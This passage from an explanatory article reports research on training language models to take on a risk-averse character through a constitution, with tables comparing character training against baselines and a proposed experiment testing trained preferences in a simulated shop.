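A 50/50 gamble between $100 and nothing has an average utility of −0.684, because the utility of $100 is −0.368 and that of nothing is −1. The certain sum with the same utility is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. An agent with this attitude would therefore choose the gamble over a certain $37, but not over a certain $39. Since the gamble pays $50 on average, the agent would give up about $12 to avoid the risk.

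The attitude is called "constant" because the gamble is worth $38 to the agent whether it already has $10 or $1 million. The agent still accepts good bets, such as a 75% chance of $600 instead of a certain $5. But it places almost no value on very large prizes, so a 10% chance of $100,000 is worth only about $11 to it, although the average payoff is $10,000.

The researchers described this attitude in a "constitution", a list of first-person statements such as "I am content with enough". They put the list in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trained a second copy to respond the same way without the list. The training used 960 open-ended situations, such as whether to leave a secure job for one that pays 20% more. None of them was a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities.

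For comparison, they trained other copies directly on such menus. Two of these baselines each learned from a set of 1,000 worked answers, and one of the sets included questions with tied options. A third learned from 600 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose what the target attitude recommends on new menus with medium to enormous stakes. The character column shows the best of 12 constitutions, and the last column shows the best of the three baselines.

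| Model | Untrained | Character training | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44% | 54% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 19% | 39% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 86% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 91% | 89% |

Both Gemma models took on the character almost completely, but both Qwen models only partly. Dhoot and colleagues also trained each model on an unrelated character who looks after a small-town mineral collection. This raised the Gemma models' scores only to 22% and 19%, so most of their improvement came from the content of the constitution rather than from training itself.

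The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution. The Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens and then improved sharply, so the method would have appeared not to work in a shorter experiment. Statements about what the model is like also worked better on all four models than procedures for it to follow.

### When the menu disappears

Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format in ways that neither the character-trained models nor the baselines had seen in training:

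- The choice is part of a larger piece of work that the model has to produce.
- The model commits to an option by calling a software tool.
- Words such as "likely" and "unlikely" replace the numerical probabilities.
- There is no menu, and the model decides what percentage of a budget to put into a gamble.

On the two Qwen models, the trained character averaged 0.90 and 0.95 across these tests, where 1 means always following the target attitude. The baselines scored between 0.46 and 0.57. On the Gemma models, the baselines matched or exceeded the trained character. The results on ordinary menus were nearly the reverse, with character training doing better on Gemma and worse on Qwen.

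The instructions may explain part of the reversal. On the ordinary menus, every model had instructions to think briefly and reply with only an option's label. The new tests dropped those instructions, and the constitution includes one to write out the calculation before choosing. The Qwen models may have learned the attitude better than the first test suggested, but needed to write out the calculation to apply it. If so, whether a trained tendency appears when an agent shops could depend on how much the shopping software lets it write before acting.

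The baselines had particular trouble when they had no menu of options to choose from. They often reused the template of their training answers and put the whole budget into the gamble, the opposite of what their training was meant to teach. The larger Gemma model with the trained character was instead too cautious on every question in a fifth test, where a favourable gamble was the right choice. It answered without calculating and had not learned how much risk to avoid.

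The comparison somewhat favours character training, because the researchers tested the best of 12 constitutions against a single run of each baseline. However, they picked the constitution before running the new tests, so those results could not have influenced the choice.

They also replaced the model's own money with other resources. With GPU hours, a measure of computing time, the larger Gemma model's rate of following the target attitude rose from 23% to 81%. With human lives, it stayed at 15%. With a user's money, the rate rose from 21% to 26% in the larger model and from 23% to 57% in the smaller Gemma model.

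The result for a user's money matters most for shopping, and a small change there may be better than a large one. Under the constitution, the model should be cautious only with its own resources and should follow the user's preferences when handling the user's resources. The smaller model's caution seems to have spread to decisions it was not meant to cover.

As another side effect, the training made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards over later ones. When shopping, such a model might choose a cheaper blender over one that lasts longer, though the researchers did not test this.

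### What nobody has tested in a shop

| Training | What it aimed to change | Furthest test from the training | Tested as a shopper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle games with a solver (Wang and colleagues) | Competence | WebShop, where success rose from 18.8% to 22.7% | Yes |
| Economics questions (Zhou and colleagues) | Competence | New games, with clearer gains in self-play than against GPT-4o-mini | No |
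| Games with "rational" or "moral" answers (Lu and colleagues) | Tendency | Dilemmas about cars, and price-setting by two sellers | No |
| Portfolio choices (Buchanan and Foster) | Tendency | New portfolios in the same format | No |
| A cautious character (Dhoot and colleagues) | Tendency | Tool calls, decisions inside other work, and other resources | No |

The evidence that tendencies carry over is in some ways stronger than the evidence that competence does, since training changed some models' choices by 70 percentage points or more and part of the change remained when the format changed. But the models in those tests never had to find their options, because even the test with a tool call described the gambles in the prompt.

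Researchers could test this directly with the two blenders. They would use short questions to train one copy of a model to value an extra star at $30 and another to value it at $50. If the training carries over, the first should buy blender A and the second blender B. A third copy, trained on unrelated material, would be the control. All three would use the same simulated shop, with the positions of the blenders changing at random.

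The researchers would also have to record which product pages each copy opened, because training can change what an agent buys just by making it better at searching. The agent in the earlier example bought B in 40% of its runs because it found B in only half of them. If training on puzzle games let it find B in three quarters of its runs, it would buy B in 60%, with no change in its preferences.
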